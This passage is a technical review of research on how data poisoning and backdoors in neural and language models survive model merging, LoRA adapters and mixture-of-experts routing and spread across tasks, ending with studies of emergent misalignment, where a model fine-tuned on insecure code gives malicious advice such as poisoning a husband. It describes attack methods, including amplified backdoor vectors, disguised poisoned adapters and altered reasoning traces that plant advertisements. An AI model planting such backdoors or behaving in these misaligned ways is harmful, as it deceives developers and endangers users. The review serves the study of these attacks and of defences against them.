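Merging almost completely disabled the plain backdoor, regardless of the other models' tasks. The optimized backdoor survived, and on CIFAR100 it worked much better when the other models were trained for different tasks. *Backdoor Vectors* offers an explanation. Task vectors for different tasks are almost at right angles (their cosine similarity is close to zero), so they barely interfere with the attack. The task vectors of two unpoisoned models for the same task have a similarity of about 0.55, and their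 shared direction opposes the attack. A multi-task merge is thus easier to attack, because none of the other models was trained to classify the attacker's images.

The last row overstates what the poison did, because optimized triggers also work on merges of clean models alone.

An attacker can also make a plain backdoor survive merging. *Backdoor Vectors* subtracts several clean models from a backdoored one, keeps only the weights whose differences all have the same sign, and adds up the differences. The plain trigger's success rate then rose to 100% in all four settings, while accuracy in the multi-task merges fell by about 1.3 points. Adding up the differences makes the change to the weights larger, but size alone wasn't enough. When the researchers kept the same number of weights chosen at random, success in the multi-task merges was only 18.5% and 2.6%. The method requires editing the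 weights directly, so an attacker who can only poison training data can't use it.

### Reaching another contributor's task

All of those success rates are for images from the attacker's own task, so they measure whether a backdoor survives merging but not whether it spreads to other tasks. *LoBAM* (2024) distinguishes between on-task and off-task attacks. In an on-task attack, the attacker wants the merged model to misclassify images from the attacker's own dataset. In an off-task attack, the images come from another contributor's task, so the attack is indirect.

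The best evidence on off-task attacks comes from an older paper, *BadMerging* (2024). The attacker contributed a CIFAR100 model and wanted the merged model to classify triggered images from a car dataset as an Acura RL. The attacker had five reference images of the target class but not the other contributor's data. With standard merging by task vectors, a plain trigger succeeded 1.41% of the time and the full attack 96.28%. With four more elaborate merging methods, the full attack still succeeded between 89% and 95% of the time. When the attacker contributed an ImageNet100 model instead, the success rate was at least 92% with every method.

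The full attack combines an optimized trigger with a special training loss that prepares the backdoor to be weakened by merging. The optimized trigger alone succeeded 48.35% of the time, and the special loss alone succeeded 6.58% of the time. Poison can therefore cross from one contributor's task to another's without joint training, but ordinary poisoned data seems to be a poor way to do it. An attacker who could corrupt an honest contributor's dataset but not the training procedure would probably do best with an optimized trigger, though part of the 48% might come from the trigger also fooling clean models.

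*From Parameters to Feature Space* notes that there are few defences for merging. It proposes training an extra vector on a task designed to oppose backdoors and merging that in as well. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) deals with a developer who has only the finished models and doesn't know whether any of them is poisoned. Its method limits the merge to parts of the weights that seem less open to attack.

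*Backdoor Vectors* proposes a simpler defense. The developer plants a white-square backdoor in their own model, computes its vector and subtracts that vector from the merged model. This can help against unknown attacks because backdoors with optimized triggers resemble one another, often more than clean models for the same task do. In a merge of ten ImageNet100 models, the subtraction lowered the success rate of an optimized attack from 84% to 67% and reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. It had almost no effect on the strengthened version of the attack, which succeeded 99.99% of the time before the subtraction and 99.83% after.

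### One adapter per task

If shared weights carry the poison, a developer can try sharing fewer of them. The most common way to do this with language models is an adapter made by LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a large weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small correction:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, $B$ might have 8 columns and $A$ 8 rows. The adapter then has 65,536 numbers for this matrix, 0.4% of the 16.8 million in $W$.

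Suppose a company trains a separate adapter for each task on the same clean base model. Poison in the translation data can change only the translation adapter. The model summarizes documents with the base weights and the summarization adapter. Neither was trained on the poisoned data, so the poison cannot affect the summaries, and no experiment is needed to show this. But the tasks also cannot learn from one another, and share only what the base model already knows. For the smallest tasks at Walmart, this would probably be a considerable loss.

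The guarantee also ends when somebody combines adapters. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes an attack that exploits the separation. The attacker downloads a popular adapter, merges it with the base model and trains a second, heavily poisoned adapter on top, which at first contains the whole backdoor. The attacker then merges the two adapters and chooses how much weight to give the poisoned one. More weight makes the backdoor stronger but easier to discover. The merged adapter looks like an ordinary one for the original task.

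*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) notes that public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of adapters, which people often merge into their models after only a brief check. It finds that poisoned training data can reliably plant backdoors in adapters despite their small size.

An adapter can also affect other tasks while it is loaded, because the language model applies it to every prompt, including requests unrelated to the adapter's task. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) gives some indirect evidence that poison in an adapter has broad effects. It looks at the refusal direction, the direction in a model's internal features that separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter for a clean task moved this direction moderately away from the base model's. Five adapters with different kinds of backdoor moved it much further, and the measurement didn't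 require any triggered inputs. A single clean adapter is a weak baseline, and a shift in the features needn't change the model's answers. Still, a company that relies on separate adapters should make sure that its software loads each one only for its own task.

### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model also seems to keep tasks apart. Some of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a gate chooses a few of them for each piece of the input:

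$$y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{Top-}K(x)}p_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, $p_i(x)$ is the weight the gate gives it, and $\text{Top-}K(x)$ is the set of $K$ experts with the highest scores. If translation mostly uses experts 1 to 4 and arithmetic mostly uses experts 5 to 8, poisoned translation data will mainly change the first four. Arithmetic should then be fairly safe from general damage.

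A backdoor can get around this because the gate chooses experts based on the input alone, without a task label. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) describes an attack that finds the experts most sensitive to a trigger, then retrains the model to send triggered inputs only to those experts, while clean inputs can still use all of them. The backdoor ends up in a small part of the network, which helps the model behave normally on clean inputs. But if an arithmetic question contains the trigger, the gate may well send it to the same poisoned experts. All tasks also share the gate and the layers between the experts, so poison can spread through those too.

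*BadMoE* (2025) instead hides the backdoor in experts that the attacked task rarely uses. Other tasks in a multi-task model may use those experts often, and it is unclear whether those tasks would suffer even without the trigger. No published experiment seems to have poisoned one task of a mixture-of-experts model and measured the damage to the others, so any protection from separate experts appears untested.

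## Poisoned tasks in the instruction tuning of language models

In instruction tuning, nothing in the architecture stops poison in one task from affecting the others. Two studies from 2023 found that poison spread even to tasks absent from the training data. The PoisonForge benchmark of May 2026 found almost no spread. Most of the difference comes from what triggers the misbehaviour and whether the clean training data include examples of normal behaviour in the same circumstances.

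### A name that disrupts unseen tasks

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned versions of the T5 language model with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. Their first experiment used ten training datasets of about 500 examples each, half for judging sentiment and half for detecting toxic comments. They poisoned five of the ten with negative texts that mentioned "James Bond" and were labeled positive. They then inserted the name into negative texts from 13 other datasets and counted how often the model classified them as positive.

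With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training data, the 3-billion-parameter model was wrong 92.8% of the time, while its ordinary accuracy didn't change. When the attacker could use only correctly labelled examples, 100 of them produced an error rate of 55.6%, and 400 produced 77.6%. The 13 test datasets were new to the model, but it had already been trained on the same kind of task, judging whether a text was good or bad in some sense. These results therefore show poison spreading between closely related tasks.

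The second experiment was more demanding, with 756 training tasks and 119 test tasks. The test tasks came from categories that the training data didn't include, such as title generation. The poisoned examples taught the model to answer with only the trigger phrase. When the phrase appeared in a test input, scores fell by 39.3 points on average. Inserting the phrase also lowered an unpoisoned model's scores by 8.1 points, partly because the reference answer no longer fitted the altered text. The poison therefore accounts for roughly 31 of the 39.3 points.

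Wan and colleagues then held the number of poisoned examples at 756 and changed only how many tasks they were spread over:

| Tasks containing the 756 poisoned examples | Fall in score when the phrase appears, points |
|---|---|
| None (unpoisoned model) | 8.1 |
| 2 | 10.6 |
| 18 | 8.0 to 43.5, depending on the training run |
| 36 | 42.9 to 46.0, depending on the training run |

The poison hardly spread when two tasks had 378 poisoned examples each, but it spread to almost every task when 36 tasks had 21 each. The number of poisoned examples per task mattered much less than the number of poisoned tasks, since five examples per task still produced a fall of 38.8 points.

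Model size had opposite effects in the two experiments. In the first, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the 770-million-parameter model. In the second, the smallest model lost 36.9 points and the largest lost 25.0. The abstract's warning that larger models are increasingly vulnerable fits only the first experiment.

### An instruction as the trigger

In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) used the instruction itself as the trigger. They took a dataset, such as one of film reviews, and picked 1% of its training examples (32 to 77, depending on the dataset), all of which already had the label the attacker wanted. They replaced the usual instruction in these examples with a different but sensible one and left the texts and labels unchanged. The model learned to give the attacker's label whenever it saw the new instruction. In FLAN-T5 models,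 the best version of this attack succeeded 95.4% of the time on average over four datasets, compared with 46% for the best attack that placed triggers in the text.

They then tested the poisoned models on 15 datasets they had not used for the poisoning, covering logical inference, word meanings, pronouns, everyday reasoning, sentiment and news topics. They describe the success rates on these datasets as high too, and conclude that one poisoned task can affect many others.

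That conclusion needs some qualification. Two of the 15 datasets contain film reviews, so they are barely new tasks for a model poisoned on film reviews. The count also includes questions whose right answer is the attacker's label, which would raise the rate even for a clean model. The trigger is also an instruction, so it specifies which task the model should do. If a prompt asks for an honest opinion of some reviews and then supplies a logic puzzle, the model is arguably still doing the old task on strange material.

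Further training on clean data from other datasets did little to remove the backdoor. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned each poisoned model on one of the other three datasets, and the attack still succeeded 74% to 100% of the time, as expected when the clean data never contain the trigger. Correct examples in the prompt helped more. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, two examples per label cut the success rate on film reviews from 96.5% to 48.6%.

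In this study the larger versions of FLAN-T5 were usually easier to poison than the smaller ones with the same number of poisoned examples.

### Ten poisoned poems among a thousand clean examples

In PoisonForge, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks plus ten poisoned examples from one further task. In the main experiments, that task was to write a poem from a title, and the poisoned poems mentioned something the attacker wanted to plant, such as "Guatemala", "birds" or the year 1997. The attack used no trigger word and was meant to make the model mention the planted item in every later poem and nowhere else.

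The ten poisoned examples made up 1% of the training set but all of its poem-writing data. On average across all models and 16 versions of the attack, 38.8% of new poems contained the planted content. Every model except Mistral-7B exceeded 70% in its worst configuration, and the highest rate was 91.5%, for Qwen-3-8B.

Spillover to other tasks averaged 0.47% and reached 6.6% at most. Only Llama-3.1-8B (1.38%) and Mistral-7B (1.33%) averaged above 1%. Mistral-7B had the second-highest spillover even though its poems were the least affected. So, as with the film-review backdoors, how strongly an attack affected the poisoned task was a poor predictor of how much it affected others.

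The models did generalize about what to insert, although they had learned a narrow rule for where to insert it. When the attacker planted years in general, the ten poems contained only seven different years, but the fine-tuned models used 39 on average, and 82% of those had never appeared in the poison.

### Training choices that weaken the attack

*PoisonForge* varied several training settings. Its default was to compute the loss only on the response. When three of the models also had to predict the words of the instruction, the average success rate fell from 38.6% to 17.7%. The effect varied a lot between models:

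| Success rate on poems, % | Loss on the response only | Loss on instruction and response |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.5 | 26.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 37.1 | 4.4 |

The explanation given is that the poison is diluted. If an instruction has 200 words and the response has 100, averaging the loss over all 300 words instead of the response alone leaves the response with a third of its former weight, and only the response contains poison. The same dilution applies to everything useful in the clean responses, so a developer would want to check how much it hurts the model's performance.

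Full fine-tuning appeared to give much stronger protection than LoRA adapters. The attack succeeded 4.7% of the time when training updated all the parameters, compared with 43.1% for LoRA. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA concentrates the poison in a small space. However, their LoRA runs used a learning rate ten times as high, so the two methods differed in more than the number of parameters trained.

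In later experiments, the effect of poisoning depended strongly on the learning rate. In *Localize-and-Detect*, a paper mainly about detecting this kind of poison, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) fully fine-tuned 72 copies of Llama-3.1-8B with 50 or 100 poisoned examples. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, none of 36 models produced the planted content in at least 60% of its responses on the target task. At $10^{-5}$, 16 of 36 did, so full fine-tuning is not a defence in itself. Wan and colleagues had similarly found in 2023 that cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduced their error rate from 92.8% to 29.9%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by 8 points.

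Doubling the number of poisoned examples from 10 to 20 strengthened the attack in seven of eight configurations, all of which used the same model and story-writing task. The largest increase was from 4.8% to 28.6%. In the eighth configuration, the rate fell from 19.6% to 9.0%, which *PoisonForge* attributes to chance variation in which examples were poisoned.

In PoisonForge, model size made almost no difference to success. After controlling for the other settings, the correlation between the two was 0.05 and not statistically significant. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier studies, because they compared sizes within one model family, while PoisonForge mixes five families that differ in much besides size.

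### Where the average hides the spread

*Localize-and-Detect* also measured spread one task at a time, and its results suggest that poison spreads much more widely. It used 108 LoRA-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each with 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples from one of three tasks in its training data. For each copy, the team generated 90 responses on each of 140 other tasks and searched them for the planted content.

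| Poisoned task | Success on that task, % | Average rate on the other 140 tasks, % | Models with a rate of at least 60% on some other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short verse | 78.3 | 2.7 | 16 of 36 |
| Turn in a conversation | 65.0 | 0.3 | 1 of 36 |
| Long story from a list of facts | 16.7 | 1.1 | 6 of 36 |

The percentages are for the median model. Before fine-tuning, the model produced planted names, words and sentences in at most 0.24% of its responses and members of a planted category in at most 3.4%, so rates of 60% can't be due to chance.

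The averages are about as low as in PoisonForge, where the same model had a spillover of 1.38%. One task with a rate of 60% adds only 0.43 points to an average over 140 tasks, so the average can be low even when the rate on one task is high. The poison could also spread to many tasks. In one model poisoned to mention years, the rate was above 10% on 106 of the 140 tasks.

In 23 of the 36 models with poison in the long-story task, the attack affected another task more than the poisoned one. In two of these models, a person's name appeared in about 80% of the answers on a different long-writing task but in only about 20% on the poisoned task. This is probably because some tasks leave more room for irrelevant content. In PoisonForge, attacks worked 22.0% of the time when the task was to expand a short summary into a story, compared with 12.3% when the story had to include given facts.

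The choice of tasks used to test for spillover affects how to read the spillover rate. PoisonForge took its other tasks from several categories, and a model that has to answer "yes" or "no" can hardly mention Guatemala. *Localize-and-Detect* left out tasks with a fixed set of answers, so it had more chances to find spread.

### Chemistry problems that change advice on privacy

Reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In *Thought-Transfer* (January 2026), Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 1,000 problems with such traces. They altered the traces of ten organic chemistry problems but kept the questions and the correct final answers. The resulting model misbehaved on a kind of question that the training data didn't contain.

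| Altered traces | Behaviour the attacker wanted | Success, % |
|---|---|---|
| Organic chemistry | Recommend an invented chemistry textbook | 79.0 |
| Organic chemistry | State a false rule about aromatic molecules | 43.0 |
| Organic chemistry | Recommend a particular VPN to people asking about online privacy | 69.0 |
| Organic chemistry | Exaggerate the anonymity that a VPN provides | 22.0 |
| Various programming tasks | Use a wrongly named software library in code that collects web pages | 98 |

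A VPN (virtual private network) encrypts a user's internet traffic and sends it through another computer. The programming experiment was larger, with 200 altered traces among 20,000 examples. The paper's main figure of over 70% is accurate for the textbook and the code, but the result for transfer from chemistry to privacy was slightly below it.

The training questions did not include the target task, but the altered reasoning traces did discuss its topic. In the privacy experiment, the attacker tried to influence answers to privacy questions by altering the traces for chemistry problems. These traces break off from the chemistry to discuss protecting sensitive data online and recommend the VPN by name.

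The attack is still indirect, but it isn't evidence that poison spreads from chemistry to unrelated subjects. In 100 test questions on other subjects, such as physics and mathematics, the models trained on poisoned chemistry traces never recommended the invented textbook or repeated the false rule.

The advertisement did, however, transfer to the fine-tuned model's final answers, even though the final answers in the altered examples never contained it. A developer who checked only the questions and answers in the dataset would have found nothing wrong.

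Chaudhari and colleagues also found that the attack grew stronger with model size, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and with the share of altered traces. Its success rate exceeded 80% when 2% of the traces were altered. Letting the model reason longer had no effect on the advertisement. For the false chemistry rule, longer reasoning at first lowered the success rate by 12 points, but the error returned when the reasoning was extended further.

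Three further epochs of training on clean data barely changed the success rate, which went from 81% to 80%. Training a smaller model on preferred and rejected solutions to mathematics problems lowered the rate from 60% to 51%, but the test had only 100 questions, so the drop could be due to chance. The same training also lowered the model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 63.8% to 51.2%.

The poisoned models scored 10 to 15 points higher than the original model on mathematics and science benchmarks, and the paper warns that this would tempt developers to use the dataset. The gain probably came from the clean reasoning data, since the scores stayed about the same when the team added more poisoned data.

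### The clash is smaller than it looks

The 2023 experiments tested for spread on inputs that contained the trigger. On inputs without it, Wan and colleagues' poisoned model scored 47.4 on the unseen tasks, slightly higher than a clean model's 46.2. They found no more spillover on these ordinary inputs than PoisonForge did.

In PoisonForge, a request for a poem serves as the trigger, so asking the poisoned model for a translation is like testing the 2023 models on texts that don't mention James Bond. However, unlike a request for a poem, which other tasks can at most resemble, a name can appear in a translation, a summary or a question.

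Part of the remaining difference could come from counting only planted words, which can miss other failures. In the 2023 experiments, Wan and colleagues trained their models to repeat the trigger phrase, but on unseen tasks the models often produced a single character or nothing. The average output was two characters long, compared with 27 for an unpoisoned model. A search for "James Bond" would have missed these failures, which Wan and colleagues found by measuring the quality of the answers.

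PoisonForge checked for general damage. On three standard benchmarks, the poisoned models' scores differed from the original models' by one point on average and by at most 3.4, and some scores rose. But these benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, so they are weak evidence of whether a model has become worse at writing a summary. *Localize-and-Detect* used the stricter control, a model with the same fine-tuning but no poison, though only for the poisoned task. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of short verse by more than 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but the poisoned models were within 0.1 of their clean counterparts. None of these studies seems to have made the same comparison on the other tasks.

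Even so, the word count probably isn't the main reason for PoisonForge's low figures, since the same kind of count showed plenty of spread when each task was examined separately.

### What the clean tasks teach

A simple model shows how the trigger and the clean data interact. Suppose a language model's tendency to misbehave when the trigger is present is the sum of a general part $w$, which applies in every task, and a part $v_i$ specific to task $i$. The $k$ poisoned tasks teach the language model that $w+v_i=1$. Another $m$ clean tasks contain the trigger but show normal behaviour, so they teach it that $w+v_i=0$.

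Many combinations of numbers satisfy these conditions. If training starts from zero and takes small steps, a linear model ends up with the combination whose squares have the smallest sum, which gives

$$w=\frac{k}{1+k+m}$$

A new task has no $v_i$ yet, so the model's tendency to misbehave on it is $w$. Clean tasks that never contain the cue don't appear in the formula, however many there are.

| Experiment | $k$ | $m$ | $w$ | Measured on tasks outside the poison |
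|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, one dataset | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | High success rates |
| Wan and colleagues, sentiment and toxicity | 5 | 0 | 0.83 | 92.8% wrong |
| Wan and colleagues, two tasks | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 2.5 points lost to the poison |
| Wan and colleagues, 36 tasks | 36 | 0 | 0.97 | About 36 points lost to the poison |
| *PoisonForge* | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | Planted content in 0.47% of answers |

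In the 2023 experiments, $m$ is zero because the clean data presumably never or rarely contained the trigger. In PoisonForge, the most general rule the model could learn is to mention Guatemala in reply to any prompt. All 20 clean tasks contradict that rule, so it gets very little weight.

The formula captures the contrast between the first four rows and the last, but it isn't accurate in detail, and it predicts far more spread from two poisoned tasks than Wan and colleagues found. A real model may need a strong tendency before it stops giving the normal answer, and 0.67 may not have been enough. A value of 0.50 seemed to be enough for Xu and colleagues, but their trigger partly turned the new task back into the old one.

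The same reasoning suggests why poison reaches similar tasks. A model could also learn to mention Guatemala whenever it writes something creative. If none of the 20 clean tasks involves creative writing, none of them contradicts this rule, and $w$ for creative tasks is 0.50 instead of 0.05. A developer who wants to confine possible poison should therefore include clean examples of tasks that resemble each other. Adding a thousand examples of arithmetic would do little to protect story-writing. (Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor in some circumstances, as the next section describes.)

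For a trigger word, the clean examples would have to contain that word. They did in the case of the film-review backdoor in reused encoders, where four extra tasks with correctly labelled texts containing the trigger stopped most of the spread. The formula gives 0.17 for one poisoned task and four correcting ones.

### Attackers who choose how far the poison spreads

If this account is right, an attacker should be able to make the same behaviour spread to other tasks or stay in one by choosing which tasks to poison. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* with several kinds of planted content, including advertisements and links to fraudulent websites, none of which needed a trigger word.

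To confine the behaviour to one task, the researchers took all the poisoned examples from that task, such as summarizing product reviews. With 25 such examples, 0.25% of the training data, the model gave biased answers on that task 69.4% of the time. According to PoisonForge, the bias did not spread to other tasks. To spread the behaviour, the researchers instead drew the poisoned examples from the whole range of tasks, and the bias appeared on tasks the model had never trained on.

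The study also tested whether poisoning passes from one model to another through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". The attacker poisoned only the teacher's data. In the confined version, the share of biased answers on the target task rose from 69.4% in the teacher to 76.9% in the student. In the spreading version, the student gave biased answers on unseen tasks about 6 to 29 times as often as the teacher.

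The teacher's rate must have been low for the ratios to be this large, because the student's rate can't exceed 100%. Where the student's rate was 29 times the teacher's, the teacher's was at most about 3.4%. Testing the teacher on unseen tasks might therefore have shown little cause for concern.

The increase is likely because every biased answer from the teacher becomes a poisoned example for the student. For example, if an attacker plants 50 examples in the teacher's data, and the teacher then inserts the advertisement into 3% of its answers to 10,000 prompts from many tasks, the student trains on 300 poisoned examples spread over many tasks. In the experiments of Wan and colleagues, poison spread furthest when the poisoned examples were distributed this way.

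## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour on unrelated tasks

Bad training data can also change a language model's general behaviour, even when nobody has chosen a specific error for it to make. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that when the researchers sent one model a message from someone who had had enough of their husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze.

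Unlike in PoisonForge, all the training examples were bad, and nobody had deliberately planted the muffin response in them. The experiment therefore shows how far the effects of training on bad examples generalize, but it doesn't measure the minimum amount of poisoned data an attacker needs.

### Insecure code and its controls

Each of the 6,000 training examples paired a request, such as to write a function that copies a file, with code that contained a vulnerability and no warning about it. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on one set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often than the fine-tuned GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave them only when the researchers asked for code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the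 first set contained only eight questions, which Betley and colleagues had picked after seeing the results because the answers were interesting. Betley and colleagues had chosen the 48 questions in the larger set in advance, so 5.9% is the better estimate.

The model still turned down a request for a napalm recipe, so it hadn't simply stopped refusing. Betley and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, and these gave far fewer malicious answers to innocent questions.

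Two control datasets used similar coding tasks. In one, the answers were secure code. In the other, they were the same insecure code as in the harmful dataset, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned, and the result for the second means that the insecure code can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues hypothesised that insecure code requested for a class is consistent with an assistant that isn't malicious.

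The teaching control has since turned out to be less clean. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated it on GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. But when they presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. (GPT-4o reached only 0.3% with the class wording, so the effect depends on the model.)

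Betley and colleagues also tried training data that contained insecure code only when a trigger was present. One of them says in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that the broad misalignment can be backdoored too.

### Models, questions and judges

Other kinds of data besides insecure code can have this effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Correct answers in the same fields didn't cause it. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than blatantly wrong advice, and it is also harder to spot when checking data by eye.

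Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the code experiment on four large models, of which Qwen3.5 is the newest. They used the original eight questions, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100:

| Average alignment score | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
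| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Secure code alone cost Qwen3-235B 11 points, a third of what insecure code cost it.

Schreiber and Goldstein measured the effect as the difference between models trained on secure and insecure code, and found it much less often. They trained 12 open models on each kind of code, in two runs with different random seeds, and gave them 240 sentences to complete. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have over 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both runs, and three other models did so in one. Across all the models, the effect grew with size. It also appeared late in training, as DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment after 8 of the 40 steps, when it had already learned at least 93% of the coding task.

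*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), a benchmark covering eight open models and 13 datasets, finds no clear relationship between model size and misalignment. It also finds that two models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways, and that deception increases most consistently. The two studies used different models and tests, so the role of size is still unsettled.

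Emergent misalignment is harder to measure than how often a model says "Guatemala", partly because somebody has to decide what counts as misaligned. Another language model usually scores each answer, and the researcher picks a cut-off. OpenAI's grader doesn't count a wish for more power as misaligned, as long as the answer isn't malicious or illegal. Schreiber and Goldstein had two models score the same 100 completions, and the rank correlation between the scores was only 0.60. When only a few per cent of answers are rated misaligned, changing the judge or cut-off could plausibly affect the measured rate as much as changing the training data.

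Fine-tuning on harmless data can produce similar rates. *Position* (2026) reports that researchers fine-tuned a model on unusual aesthetic preferences, and 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.9%) met the usual definition of emergent misalignment. The original rate for insecure code on the wider questions was the same, although the models and judges differ. Either training on unusual preferences teaches a model something about its character, or the measure detects a general disturbance from fine-tuning.

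### One direction inside the model

A shared feature could explain how training on bad code changes advice about marriage. At each layer, a language model represents its input as a vector $h$. Suppose that a unit vector $v$ in the same space represents malicious characters. Because such characters are more likely to write bad code, fine-tuning on bad code could lower the loss by shifting $h$ along $v$. Every other task that uses that layer would then receive the shifted features.

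Researchers test this by changing $h$ while the model is running. They either add the direction or remove it:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha v\qquad\qquad h\leftarrow h-(v\cdot h)\,v$$

If adding $v$ makes a normal model malicious and removing it makes a misaligned model behave, then $v$ does more than accompany the misbehaviour.

Wang and colleagues searched for features that control misalignment using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million in GPT-4o, whose activation had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data, and steered the model with each. Ten controlled misalignment well. The strongest is normally active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed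 misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

The selection guaranteed that the ten features would steer misalignment, so the better evidence is that the same feature, the toxic persona, worked on models trained in different fields, including insecure code. It increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors.

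In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) got similar results on four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models the other way brought them back almost to normal.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter is enough to cause the effect. The correction $BA$ in such an adapter is the product of a single column $B$ and a single row $A$. Whatever the input $x$, the adapter adds $B\,(A x)$, which is a multiple of the same direction $B$.

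In 2025, Soligo and colleagues extracted a direction from each of several misaligned models by taking a difference of average activations. The directions were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, and removing the direction found in one model reduced misalignment in another. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that these results do not show whether the same components of the network produce the effect each time.

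### Doubts about a common direction

The directions that Soligo and colleagues found may be similar because the training sets were similar. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of people asking for advice and getting bad advice. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04.

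They then removed directions from the model trained on bad medical advice:

| Direction removed from the medical model | Misaligned answers, % |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48 |
| Its own | 1.30 |
| The one from insecure code | 15.28 |

Removing one direction takes away a share $c^2$ of another, where $c$ is their cosine. A cosine of 0.77 gives 59%, so removing the direction for one kind of bad advice should largely suppress another kind. The insecure-code direction has a cosine of −0.04, so removing it takes away only 0.2% and should have made no difference, but the rate of misbehaviour more than tripled. The removal must have disturbed something else in the model, perhaps something that held the misbehaviour back. A test with random directions would show whether any removal of this size has the same effect.

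These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's, where one feature worked for both code and advice. The models and methods differ. A difference of averages includes everything that separates two groups of answers, whereas a sparse autoencoder is meant to isolate one concept. The two training sets could share a persona feature that makes up only a small part of the averaged directions.

Li and colleagues propose that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt in the original model's internal representations. After fine-tuning, the nearer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged prompts in small groups and reported the best layer for each model, and both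 choices make the correlation look stronger. When they told models to act evil instead of fine-tuning them, harmfulness had no consistent relationship with distance. Rewriting training sets from advice into code, or from code into advice, cut misalignment by about half even though the content stayed the same.

This suggests that a developer could predict which tasks a bad dataset will damage. The model could still be learning a persona, but one it adopts mainly when the prompt looks like its training data.

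Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had models answer a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different people. GPT-4o gave the most extreme rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, so much of the change came from fine-tuning of any kind. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on the whole phenomenon, reporting that the effect is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data and that the evidence for a stable internal signature is limited.

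### Bad data mixed with good

Real training sets rarely contain only bad data. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in a set of 6,000 and found that mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. Either share would be very large for a poisoning attack.

Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations partly hid the misalignment it caused. Even when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix with 90% insecure code, less than 0.4% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned. When they added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data, the rate was 25.0%. It was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mix was insecure code, so the share of insecure code made little difference once the prompt contained this cue.

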